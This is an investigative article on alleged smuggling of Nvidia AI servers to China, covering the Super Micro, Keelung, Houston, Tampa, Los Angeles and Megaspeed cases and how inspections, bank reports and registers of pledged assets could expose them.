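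The audit produced a count of things that looked like servers, but a replica fails as soon as someone tries to switch it on. An auditor with a power supply and an afternoon would not have needed to test all 2,107. Even if only a tenth of them had been dummies, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 30 would have been

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

and prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone. Switching on the sample would also have let the auditor read the serial numbers stored in the hardware and compare them with Super Micro's sales records.

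Even genuine servers in those warehouses should have raised questions, because Company-1 claimed to be buying the machines for its own use. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chips that lose value every year does not normally leave them in boxes.

In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer to check on the servers. The day before the visit, surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummies and their boxes. An inspector can read a sticker without opening or powering on a server, which also makes stickers easy to fake. The test was again to compare the printed serial number with the one stored in the hardware, since a dummy has no electronic number.

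When the officer arrived, prosecutors say, Sun introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions about the servers. The officer could have asked for identification and called the firm. A better check would have been to insist on speaking to the engineers who ran the machines and seeing their usage logs, because someone from a law firm would have no reason to know what the servers were doing. Sending Super Micro a photograph of "Michael" might also have revealed that he was Super Micro's own contractor.

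### Seventeen months from suspicion to charges

The rapid growth of Company-1's purchases first raised suspicion. According to Bloomberg, it led Super Micro to audit the company and pause shipments in October 2024, a year after the scheme allegedly began and 17 months before the indictment. Super Micro's compliance team paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. Days after the August audit, BIS asked Super Micro to stop all shipments to Company-1, and that request was still in force when prosecutors brought charges seven months later. It is unclear why BIS acted when it did.

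At least $510 million worth of servers, a fifth of everything Company-1 ordered, went to China after the first audit. A competent inspection in October 2024 could have prevented that. Later inspections could mostly just help build a case, because the servers in question had already left.

David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Fortune (2026) that Super Micro's compliance function had apparently failed to detect a "Potemkin warehouse". That fairly describes the August count, but it is slightly unfair to the compliance team, which had noticed the right customer ten months earlier but lacked the authority to act. Prosecutors say that Liaw, a director and founder of the company, and Chang worked to get the holds removed. The decision to release a suspended order needed to belong to someone who outranked the sales side, or at least did not answer to it.

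Compliance checks can stop a fraudulent order when no one at the seller is helping the buyer. In an unrelated case, prosecutors allege that three people used phony buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips. One seller's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 more also failed (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

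Other people's arrests seem to have done little to deter the Super Micro group. In March 2025 an executive at Company-1 sent Liaw an article about alleged chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." According to the indictment, Liaw tried to reassure him and went back to asking about orders. That August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about further arrests. Liaw replied with sobbing emojis and, prosecutors say, continued the scheme.

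### What Sun admitted and what remains to be tried

Sun initially pleaded not guilty but changed his plea on 8 October 2026. He admitted four counts of conspiracy, to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The obstruction count was not among the three original charges and presumably relates to the December inspection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* dates his written plea agreement 12 November. The agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing on 8 September 2027, and two of his bank accounts are frozen.

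Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and is free on a $5 million bond. The judge originally set his trial for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*, but he is now due in court on 3 May 2027. Sun's plea proves nothing against Liaw, but it means a jury may hear from Sun, who admits to staging the warehouses. His testimony could matter a good deal because the messages between the two men need explaining.

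Prosecutors say that Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. (Bloomberg reported in May that he too had pleaded not guilty, but in October Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, wrote that he had yet to appear in court.)

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), released the day prosecutors published the indictment, stressed that the company was not a defendant and that the alleged conduct broke its own rules. The company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. In August it announced that an inquiry led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, though Fortune (2026) noted that the company gave little detail. Its shares fell 33% in a day after the indictment, a loss that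 may be a stronger warning to other server builders than any fine to date.

In 2006 Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid three agencies a total of about $455,000 and set up an in-house export-control programme.

### The Keelung indictment

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over another set of Super Micro servers. The prosecutors allege that the group obtained 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and got 74 of them into China. Breaking American export controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so most of the charges are for breach of trust and forgery, as AFP's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* explains.

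The sellers required a buyer to get onto an Nvidia whitelist, declare the end user and end use, and promise not to resell. Orders of eight or more servers also required a site visit. *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, describes how insiders allegedly helped the buyer through each stage. A senior salesperson at Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary explained the review process in advance so the buyer could prepare the right papers. A distributor put up the purchase money, which kept reviewers from asking where the buyer's funds came from. A manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, also surnamed Chang but not the defendant in New York, allegedly concealed that the money came from a company in mainland China. Prosecutors call him the "core figure" in releasing the chips.

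In September 2025, inspectors visited the data centre supposedly used by the buyer, a trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech. The firm had shown a price quotation for the space instead of a lease. The data centre was operating but did not have the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 B300 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Nobody objected, and the Nvidia manager told headquarters that the inspection was complete. The visit rightly tested whether the servers could run there, but the findings needed to go straight to someone with no stake in the sale. Prosecutors say the two Super Micro employees among the accused earned bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 on the deal.

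Of the 74 servers that reached China, 16 went directly from Taiwan, 50 through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers caught the scheme, which the inspection had missed, when the group declared the last 56 servers for export to Japan. They asked for a permit for strategic high-tech goods and stopped the shipment. Prosecutors put the profit on the 74 servers at $21.2 million after the cost of the machines. The 56 stopped servers would have cost about $28 million, at around $500,000 each, so the scheme as a whole probably lost money unless someone could recover them.

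The American and Taiwanese cases appear to be separate, although both involve Super Micro's Taiwan operation. Fortune describes Taiwan's investigation as a parallel probe, and the details differ:

| | New York case | Keelung case |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer on paper | Company-1, in Southeast Asia | Flying Tiger Tech, in Taiwan |
| Chips | H100, H200 and B200 | B300 |
| Alleged period | October 2023 to December 2025 | February 2025 to March 2026 |
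| Accused from Super Micro | Co-founder, Taiwan general manager, contractor | Two senior sales employees in Taiwan |
| Servers stopped at a border | None reported | 56 |

Bloomberg's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* quotes Super Micro as saying that it is not a target of the Taiwanese investigation either. The dates are still awkward for the company, because the visit to Flying Tiger's data centre came a month after BIS had asked it to stop supplying Company-1. The first of the B300 servers left for China in January 2026, while that request was still in force.

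## The Houston, Tampa and Los Angeles cases: payments and bank reporting

Prosecutors in Houston, Tampa and Los Angeles have used payment records against brokers who bought chips in the United States, apparently as ordinary customers, and sent them abroad. A smuggler can relabel a chip or leave a dummy in its place, but the buyer in China still has to pay for the real one. American sellers want dollars, which usually arrive through a bank whose records show who paid, from where and when.

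### Houston: a dormant company with $50 million

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in Texas in 2014 and left it idle for ten years. In October 2024 he began ordering Nvidia chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. By May 2025 he had agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). He and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors announced the pleas on 8 December as part of Operation Gatekeeper. On the same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

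The $160 million is the value of all the chips Hsu ordered, including those he didn't smuggle. He paid Lenovo $53 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. Officials also said they had kept about $100 million worth from leaving the country. The orders Hsu never paid for were worth close to that amount, so many of those chips had probably never left Lenovo.

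Hsu's customers in China sent their money through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. His first purchase was 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each) for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

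The second deal has the clearest payment chain. The Wire China pieced it together from court documents:

1. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired Hao Global $1.5 million.
2. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, costing $55.6 million.
3. He told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand.
4. On 24 February BIS agents detained the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta.

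The payer was a logistics company, which moves other people's goods, so it had no obvious reason to fund a deposit on 2,400 AI chips, least of all for a user in Thailand. Lenovo could not see that the money came from a logistics company, because it received the deposit from Hao Global. Hao Global's bank could see the source of the money but may not have known what it was for.

Lenovo had reason to wonder how a company with no trading history could afford $160 million of chips. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said at a news conference that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. That may be true, but Lenovo could have asked for Hao Global's accounts and a bank's confirmation of where the funds came from, which would have been harder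 to fake than a statement about the end user.

After Atlanta, the smugglers moved their goods through warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there, directed by Fanyue Gong, covered Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The export papers described the boards as "adapters" bound for Canada. A tip about pallets in New Jersey exposed the warehouses on 10 May 2025, and an undercover agent watched the relabelling two days later. BIS then took away equipment worth about $30 million.

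The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered $1 million to get them back. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against another defendant, Benlin Yuan, describes the payment. The smugglers' negotiator arranged for an American company to wire the money and asked the undercover agent for a fictitious invoice to justify it. The $1 million was wired on 27 May to a Houston account set up by the government. The transfer would have looked to the bank like an American company paying a bill.

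Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, and prosecutors say he organised the team that inspected the chips before the ransom was paid. BIS detained the goods again the next day and, as Yuan understood it, asked for an invoice and proof of payment. According to Fox, Yuan's colleagues began to devise a cover story. One version named a Colorado company as the seller, but in their own notes they called it a shell that could not withstand scrutiny and suggested building it a website. Another version named a company in Singapore, but BIS might obtain that company's records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions.

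The group planned to write the missing contracts and invoices afterwards, but it could not backdate a bank transfer. Asking for proof of payment was therefore much more useful than asking for another signed form.

Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities and faces up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty. Judge Kenneth Hoyt had ordered prosecutors to produce White House communications about allowing chip sales to China, but in June 2026 he dropped the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The dispute was about what the defence could see, not about excluding evidence from the trial.

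### Tampa: a property firm that bought chips

The Tampa case is much smaller, and its front company, Janford Realtor, was less plausible. The company never took part in a property transaction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). In November 2025, prosecutors charged Janford's owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, along with Jing Chen, a Chinese citizen on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama.

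According to the indictment, Ho, Li and Chen found buyers in China before ordering chips through Janford and another American company (Fortune, 2025). The conspirators received more than $3.89 million in wires from China. Janford paid $2 million to Raymond's company, according to *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that this company, Bitworks, was a distributor that had acquired the hardware legally.

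The group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped a later export of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and another of 50 H200s.

Florida property firms can receive money from abroad for ordinary reasons, since foreigners buy houses there, but they would normally pass it on to someone selling a property. Janford instead sent $2 million to a computer distributor in another state. To notice the mismatch, a bank would have had to compare incoming and outgoing payments, and it was probably the only outsider that could. Raymond also knew that his customer was called Janford Realtor, but prosecutors say he was part of the conspiracy.

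### Los Angeles: $176 million from Malaysia

Greg Lui had a more convincing business. He owned Earthmade Computer, a technology company in the City of Industry, east of Los Angeles, and it is ordinary for such a company to sell servers to customers in Asia. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China, after telling American manufacturers that the users were in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

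Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysia-based shipment companies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. In one order, according to the indictment, Earthmade bought 27 servers with H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.

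The payments alone would have given Earthmade's bank little reason for suspicion. Both the payers and the declared destination were in Malaysia, and the buyer's money was going to a real computer company. It was odd for shipping companies to pay such large sums for computers, but without the email or the shipping records, that could simply have meant they were buying for a data centre. The email is the strongest evidence of where the 27 servers went, though a jury has yet to hear it. The payments help to show the size of the trade.

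### Why prosecutors add money-laundering charges

Prosecutors charged Lui and all four Tampa defendants with conspiring to launder money. Laundering usually means disguising the proceeds of a crime, but the main federal statute, section 1956 of Title 18, also covers sending money into or out of the United States with the intent to promote certain crimes, including smuggling goods out of the country. For that offence, the money does not have to come from crime, so a wire from Shenzhen to Tampa intended to promote smuggling can be laundering even if the Chinese company paying for the servers earned the money honestly.

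Prosecutors can also charge transfers separately. Ho faces nine counts of money laundering as well as the conspiracy, and four counts of breaking export-control law. Raymond faces seven laundering counts and two export counts. Each laundering count carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for smuggling. A laundering conviction also lets the government confiscate property involved in the transfers, which can include money in a bank account even when the chips are already in China.

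A laundering charge still requires the government to prove intent, so a defendant can argue that he thought the servers were staying in Malaysia. The payment route can help prove intent, because an honest exporter has little reason to collect payment through a property firm. Prosecutors do not always bring a laundering charge. The Houston case has the best-documented money trail of the three, but the charges they announced there in December 2025 were for smuggling and export offences.

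The maximum terms are a poor guide to what a smuggler can expect. Lui could face 50 years in prison if convicted on every count (Khaleej Times, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling*, 2026). But in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). One case does not show what sentence is typical, but terms of that length would do little to offset the profit on a large shipment.

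### How banks report suspicious payments

American banks must report suspicious payments to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial-crime unit, by filing a suspicious activity report. A bank must file one if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves illegal funds, lacks an apparent lawful purpose or uses the bank to facilitate a crime, including evading export controls.

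Banks and other financial firms file millions of these reports a year, so investigators need a way to find those about exports. In November 2023 the two agencies asked banks to put the phrase "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" in any report about suspected evasion of export controls, except in cases involving Russia, which already had their own phrase (FinCEN and BIS, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2023). The notice is broader than AI chips, but it lists them and graphics processing units among the technologies that banks should scrutinise. BIS uses the reports in its investigations, and its head of export enforcement said that the phrase would also lead to more additions to the Entity List (BIS, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2023).

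The notice also gives banks a list of warning signs. Here is how three of them apply to the brokers:

| Warning sign | Houston | Tampa | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods do not fit the buyer's line of business | Company had no business before October 2024 | Property firm buying AI chips | No: a computer company |
| Payments come from likely transshipment points | Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore | Wires came from China | Malaysia |
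| Final recipient appears to be a logistics or trading company | Hong Kong logistics company on one shipment of "adapters" | Not reported | Not reported, but two shipment companies paid |

The largest of the three cases clearly matches only one sign, which also fits a lot of honest trade with Malaysia. Suppose that five of a bank's 10,000 trading customers are smuggling chips, and that a screening rule catches four of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The bank's staff would have to look into about 204 customers, 200 of them innocent. FinCEN and BIS tell banks to weigh all the circumstances because no single sign is necessarily proof. The first sign in the table would be more useful, but a bank can apply it only if it knows what the customer is buying, which is more likely when it finances the trade and holds the contracts than when it only processes a wire.

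It is hard to tell whether bank reports played any part in these prosecutions, because federal law forbids banks to reveal that they have filed one. A report could have helped start an investigation without appearing in the indictment. In Houston, the known breakthroughs were the detained shipment and the tip about the warehouse. Payment records clearly helped prosecutors reconstruct what had happened after the smuggling was discovered.

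A bank's report could in principle arrive before the chips leave. Banks generally have 30 days to file after first detecting something suspicious. If Hao Global's bank had become suspicious of Fortune Global's wire on the day it arrived, the deadline would have been 14 February 2025, ten days before the baseboards reached Atlanta. That would have been enough time only if an investigator read the report quickly and could find out from Lenovo what Hsu had ordered. BIS would have a better chance of acting in time if sellers also had to tell it about large orders from new companies, because it could then match the order with the payment.

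American banks also see only part of the chain. If a company in Shenzhen pays a front company in Malaysia through Asian banks, no American bank may handle the transfer. An American bank later sees money arrive from Malaysia, perhaps with an ordinary-looking invoice for computer equipment. In the Houston case, invoices showed a second Colorado company selling "adapters" to the Hong Kong logistics company, but agents could not find a valid bank account for the seller. Someone would have had to compare customs papers with bank records to notice this. The men who relabelled the chips took their wages in cash, so those payments left no bank record.

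Old bank records mostly help to convict people. A bank must keep a suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years, which gives investigators time to reconstruct a scheme. The Los Angeles indictment came at least 21 months after the last of Earthmade's 2024 payments, and if prosecutors are right, the servers had long been in China by then.

People who handle the goods may notice a scheme sooner than a bank does, but they do not have a bank's duty to report it. Erich Grunewald, co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate, told The Wire China that someone had reported the New Jersey chips "out of the goodness of their heart". He pointed to a bill in Congress that would give people a stronger incentive to report export violations, and said BIS should ideally be able to pay them a share of the penalty. Even a small share of the penalty on a $30 million shipment could exceed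 a warehouse worker's annual pay.

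## Megaspeed: who owned and financed a $4.6 billion buyer of chips

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia within three years of its founding. It had imported at least $4.6 billion worth by November 2025, and American investigators suspect that some of it went on to China. The company denies this, and prosecutors had announced no charges by early December 2026. Much of the evidence is public. In many countries anyone can look up who holds a company's shares and who has a claim on its equipment, and journalists, a non-profit and a short seller have done so for Megaspeed. Banks must keep their reports of suspicious payments secret.

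US officials are looking into whether Megaspeed moved chips to China without licences and whether it was in practice a Chinese company, despite its registration in Singapore, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. If it was Chinese, its purchases could be illegal even if every chip is still in Malaysia, because the export rules also depend on where a buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

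### From a Chinese games firm to a Singapore shell company

Megaspeed began as the overseas unit of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud-computing company. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) found that 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. About five months after the first chip controls in October 2022, 7Road sold the unit to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, who is usually known as Alice Huang. She had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road.

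In November 2023 Huang Le Ltd. sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) reports that Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days later. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

Two sales in about eight months changed Megaspeed's legal position. As a 7Road subsidiary, it would have needed licences that BIS would normally refuse. After the sales, it had no Chinese parent company on paper. Nvidia's compliance staff accepted this, and Nvidia later described Megaspeed as a business with "no China shareholders".

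The New York Times looked for the new owner at the shell company's address and found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. At Megaspeed's office in Singapore, a human resources manager said that most of the directors were based in China and most of the clients were Chinese. C4ADS traced the ownership structure and concluded only that Megaspeed's ultimate beneficial owners (the people who control a company or profit from it in the end) "may have ties" to China. That caution is sensible because a share register does not show whether the named shareholder holds the shares for someone else, and the British Virgin Islands does not publish its companies' shareholders.

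Alice Huang's role is also unclear. On paper she was managing director only from March to November 2023, but she later described herself as chief executive. The company says she left on 30 August 2025.

### 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 catalogued

Megaspeed bought most of its chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. An early shipment, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur on 27 June 2024, contained $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips. Speedmatrix's registered address was a dilapidated shopfront with a construction company's sign. Most of the servers came from Aivres, a Californian company whose Chinese parent, Inspur, has been on the Entity List since 2023. Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is an American company.

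Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, Bloomberg counted imports of at least 136,000 processors by November 2025, more than half of them Blackwells. Megaspeed had made most of its purchases in the six weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule's mid-May 2025 deadline, a deadline that had also hurried Super Micro's customer. But when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors. Assuming 80% of the 50,000 missing chips were B200s, Epoch AI estimates that they were worth roughly $1.7 billion and had the computing power of 111,000 H100s.

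The published counts don't quite match. If more than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older, so Nvidia's 86,000 should include at least 18,000 Blackwells. But Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, according to inventory details that US officials received. The others may have been in warehouses, or Megaspeed may have owned older chips that the customs data missed. If it had no Blackwells in storage, more than 60,000 were missing.

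The innocent explanation is that Megaspeed bought early to beat the deadline, then had to wait for buildings and electricity. Blackwell racks need far more power and cooling than older servers, so a site that can run H800s may not be able to run them. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, though he would not say whether the stored quantity matched the gap. Megaspeed also had a real business to supply. *MegaSpeed*, a short SemiAnalysis review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, named Alibaba as the company's main customer and described a massive expansion across Malaysia. Renting chips abroad to a Chinese company was generally lawful at the time.

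However, leaving $1.7 billion worth of chips in storage would cost about $1.2 million a day if they lose their value evenly over four years. A company might accept that for a few months while an electrical substation is finished, but the storage explanation becomes harder to believe after a year. In 2024 Megaspeed also told investors that it had built its largest cluster in a "specific area", without naming the country, and illustrated this with a rendering of the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data-centre development in Shanghai. According to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia hardware at that project but no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted it there.

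Counting the processors' serial numbers would settle much of this. Megaspeed announced on 12 November 2026 that an American law firm would carry out a full inventory of its processors. The result will be more convincing if someone other than Megaspeed chooses which boxes the firm opens.

### Inspections, the no-sale decision and the Entity List

In September 2024, long before Bloomberg counted the chips, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor because of suspicions about how much the company was buying. People familiar with the visit told The New York Times that some of the Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. A smuggler could ship boxed servers elsewhere after an inspection. US officials passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities, but they had no conclusive evidence, and Megaspeed made its largest purchases later.

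In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later said that Megaspeed had obstructed some of Nvidia's checks on delivered goods. Outlook India's *'Our Chips Are Being Smuggled'* quotes him as saying Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped the sales.

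Nvidia kept defending Megaspeed in public for months afterwards. In October 2025 a spokesman said that employees had visited that week and found no evidence of diversion. He confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why. In mid-November Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips "are where they are supposed to be". By mid-December it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them. The October statement may have been literally true, but inspectors who cannot open all the boxes will often find no evidence of diversion even when chips have been diverted. Nvidia should have mentioned that limit, since other people were relying on its inspections. Megaspeed cited them in its defence, along with visits by US and Malaysian officials, Protos reported.

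A private no-sale list also binds only the company that keeps it. A server builder that did not know about the decision could lawfully have kept supplying Megaspeed. Customs records seem to include deliveries after June 2025, including a batch of Blackwells that Bloomberg found had arrived that November. The chips may have been part of earlier orders, but a public listing in June would still have stopped them.

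BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. This was 17 months after Nvidia's decision and 26 months after BIS's own official saw the boxes. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* lists the six other companies that BIS added that day: Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata; three Malaysian subsidiaries, including Speedmatrix; a Thai subsidiary; and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the entry lacked the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

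Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. BIS had listed nobody since October 2025. Reuters reported in June that the administration was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with China (cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*). So the delay may have had as much to do with diplomacy as with weak evidence.

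### Jensen Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion, and in November 2025 he repeated that Nvidia's checks had found none. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he now blamed a supply chain in which the smuggler was "our customers' customers' customer". But he said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating it and its affiliates.

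Huang also said that Nvidia was learning "in real time" which companies and financial entities Megaspeed was affiliated with, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Nvidia had already made Megaspeed a partner three years earlier. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Her opening statement is in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

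Senators also asked about his sexual relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. By his account, it lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, so it overlapped with Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed and with the no-sale decision. He did not tell Nvidia's board or the government. Had the board known, it could have kept him away from decisions about Megaspeed and told compliance staff to report to someone else. The relationship doesn't explain why Nvidia approved the company in the first place. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that he testified they met at the end of 2023, at a dinner for new cloud customers. The relationship also didn't prevent Teter from cutting Megaspeed off.

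US officials suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, but the allegation is unproved and she faces no public charges. Jensen Huang says he does not believe it, and China calls it groundless. Singapore's authorities say they never investigated her for espionage. They did investigate suspected false declarations about server purchases, but found too little evidence to establish an offence.

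### A pledge to Alibaba's buying arm

Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, so somebody else must have paid for the chips. The best evidence of who did comes from a 40-page report on Nvidia that Culper Research, a New York firm, published in May 2026. Culper is a short seller that had bet against Nvidia's shares and stood to profit if the report alarmed investors. According to CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties*, the shares had lost 25% of their value by mid-November, most conspicuously after the news about Jensen Huang.

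The firm read company accounts and filings in Singapore and Malaysia. They suggest that the money moved like this:

1. Alibaba lent money to Apex, its procurement company in Singapore. In March 2025 Apex owed its parent $4.2 billion.
2. Apex paid suppliers in advance. Its prepayments stood at $4.1 billion on the same date.
3. Megaspeed received $2.9 billion in "refundable deposits" during 2024 from a source that its accounts do not name.
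4. Megaspeed passed $2.9 billion on to its subsidiaries, such as Speedmatrix.
5. Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion worth of goods between December 2024 and January 2026, $4.0 billion of it from Aivres.

The evidence is weakest between the second and third steps, because neither set of accounts identifies Apex as the source of the deposits. Culper connected the two steps through a charge that Speedmatrix registered in June 2024, which pledged its entire business to Apex as security.

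A charge is a lender's claim on a borrower's assets. If Speedmatrix failed, Apex could take the servers before other creditors got anything. Because the borrower keeps and uses the equipment, another lender could mistake it for unpledged property. Singapore and Malaysia therefore require companies to register charges, normally within 30 days, and an unregistered charge generally cannot be enforced against a liquidator. This gives a lender with billions at stake a strong reason to make sure the charge is on the public record, even if the parties would prefer privacy.

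A search of registered charges is therefore a very good customer check. Speedmatrix pledged everything it owned to Apex in the same month that it received the H800 servers, almost a year before the buying rush of spring 2025. Nvidia or Aivres could have found the charge in the Malaysian register that summer, then used Singapore's register to trace Apex to Alibaba. Nvidia's assurance that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders did not rule out a Chinese lender with a claim on all the assets of Megaspeed's main subsidiary.

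The pledge does not prove smuggling. A customer that pays billions in advance for computing power will want security, and if Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer, the arrangement could have been an ordinary prepayment for servers that stayed in Malaysia. The pledge also doesn't make Alibaba the owner. A lender can have great influence over a company without becoming its parent, and the parent is what matters under the export rules. The register entry that Culper describes does not settle whether Megaspeed was Chinese in practice. That would depend on the terms of the deal, such as whether Apex could choose what Megaspeed bought or who ran it.

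Anyone can check these filings, so Culper's interest in the result matters more for its anonymous interviews. One source said Bridge Data Centres had dropped Megaspeed as a tenant after finding that Megaspeed used the site for dummy servers, but Bridge declined to give its reason. An unnamed Megaspeed employee said Alice Huang was "actually still our boss". Culper also believes Megaspeed is affiliated with OBON, the Thai company that Bloomberg's sources identified as the buyer in the Super Micro indictment. Epoch AI thinks Megaspeed and the buyer in the indictment were different companies, because they appear to have had different suppliers.

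### What a Chinese loan register can show

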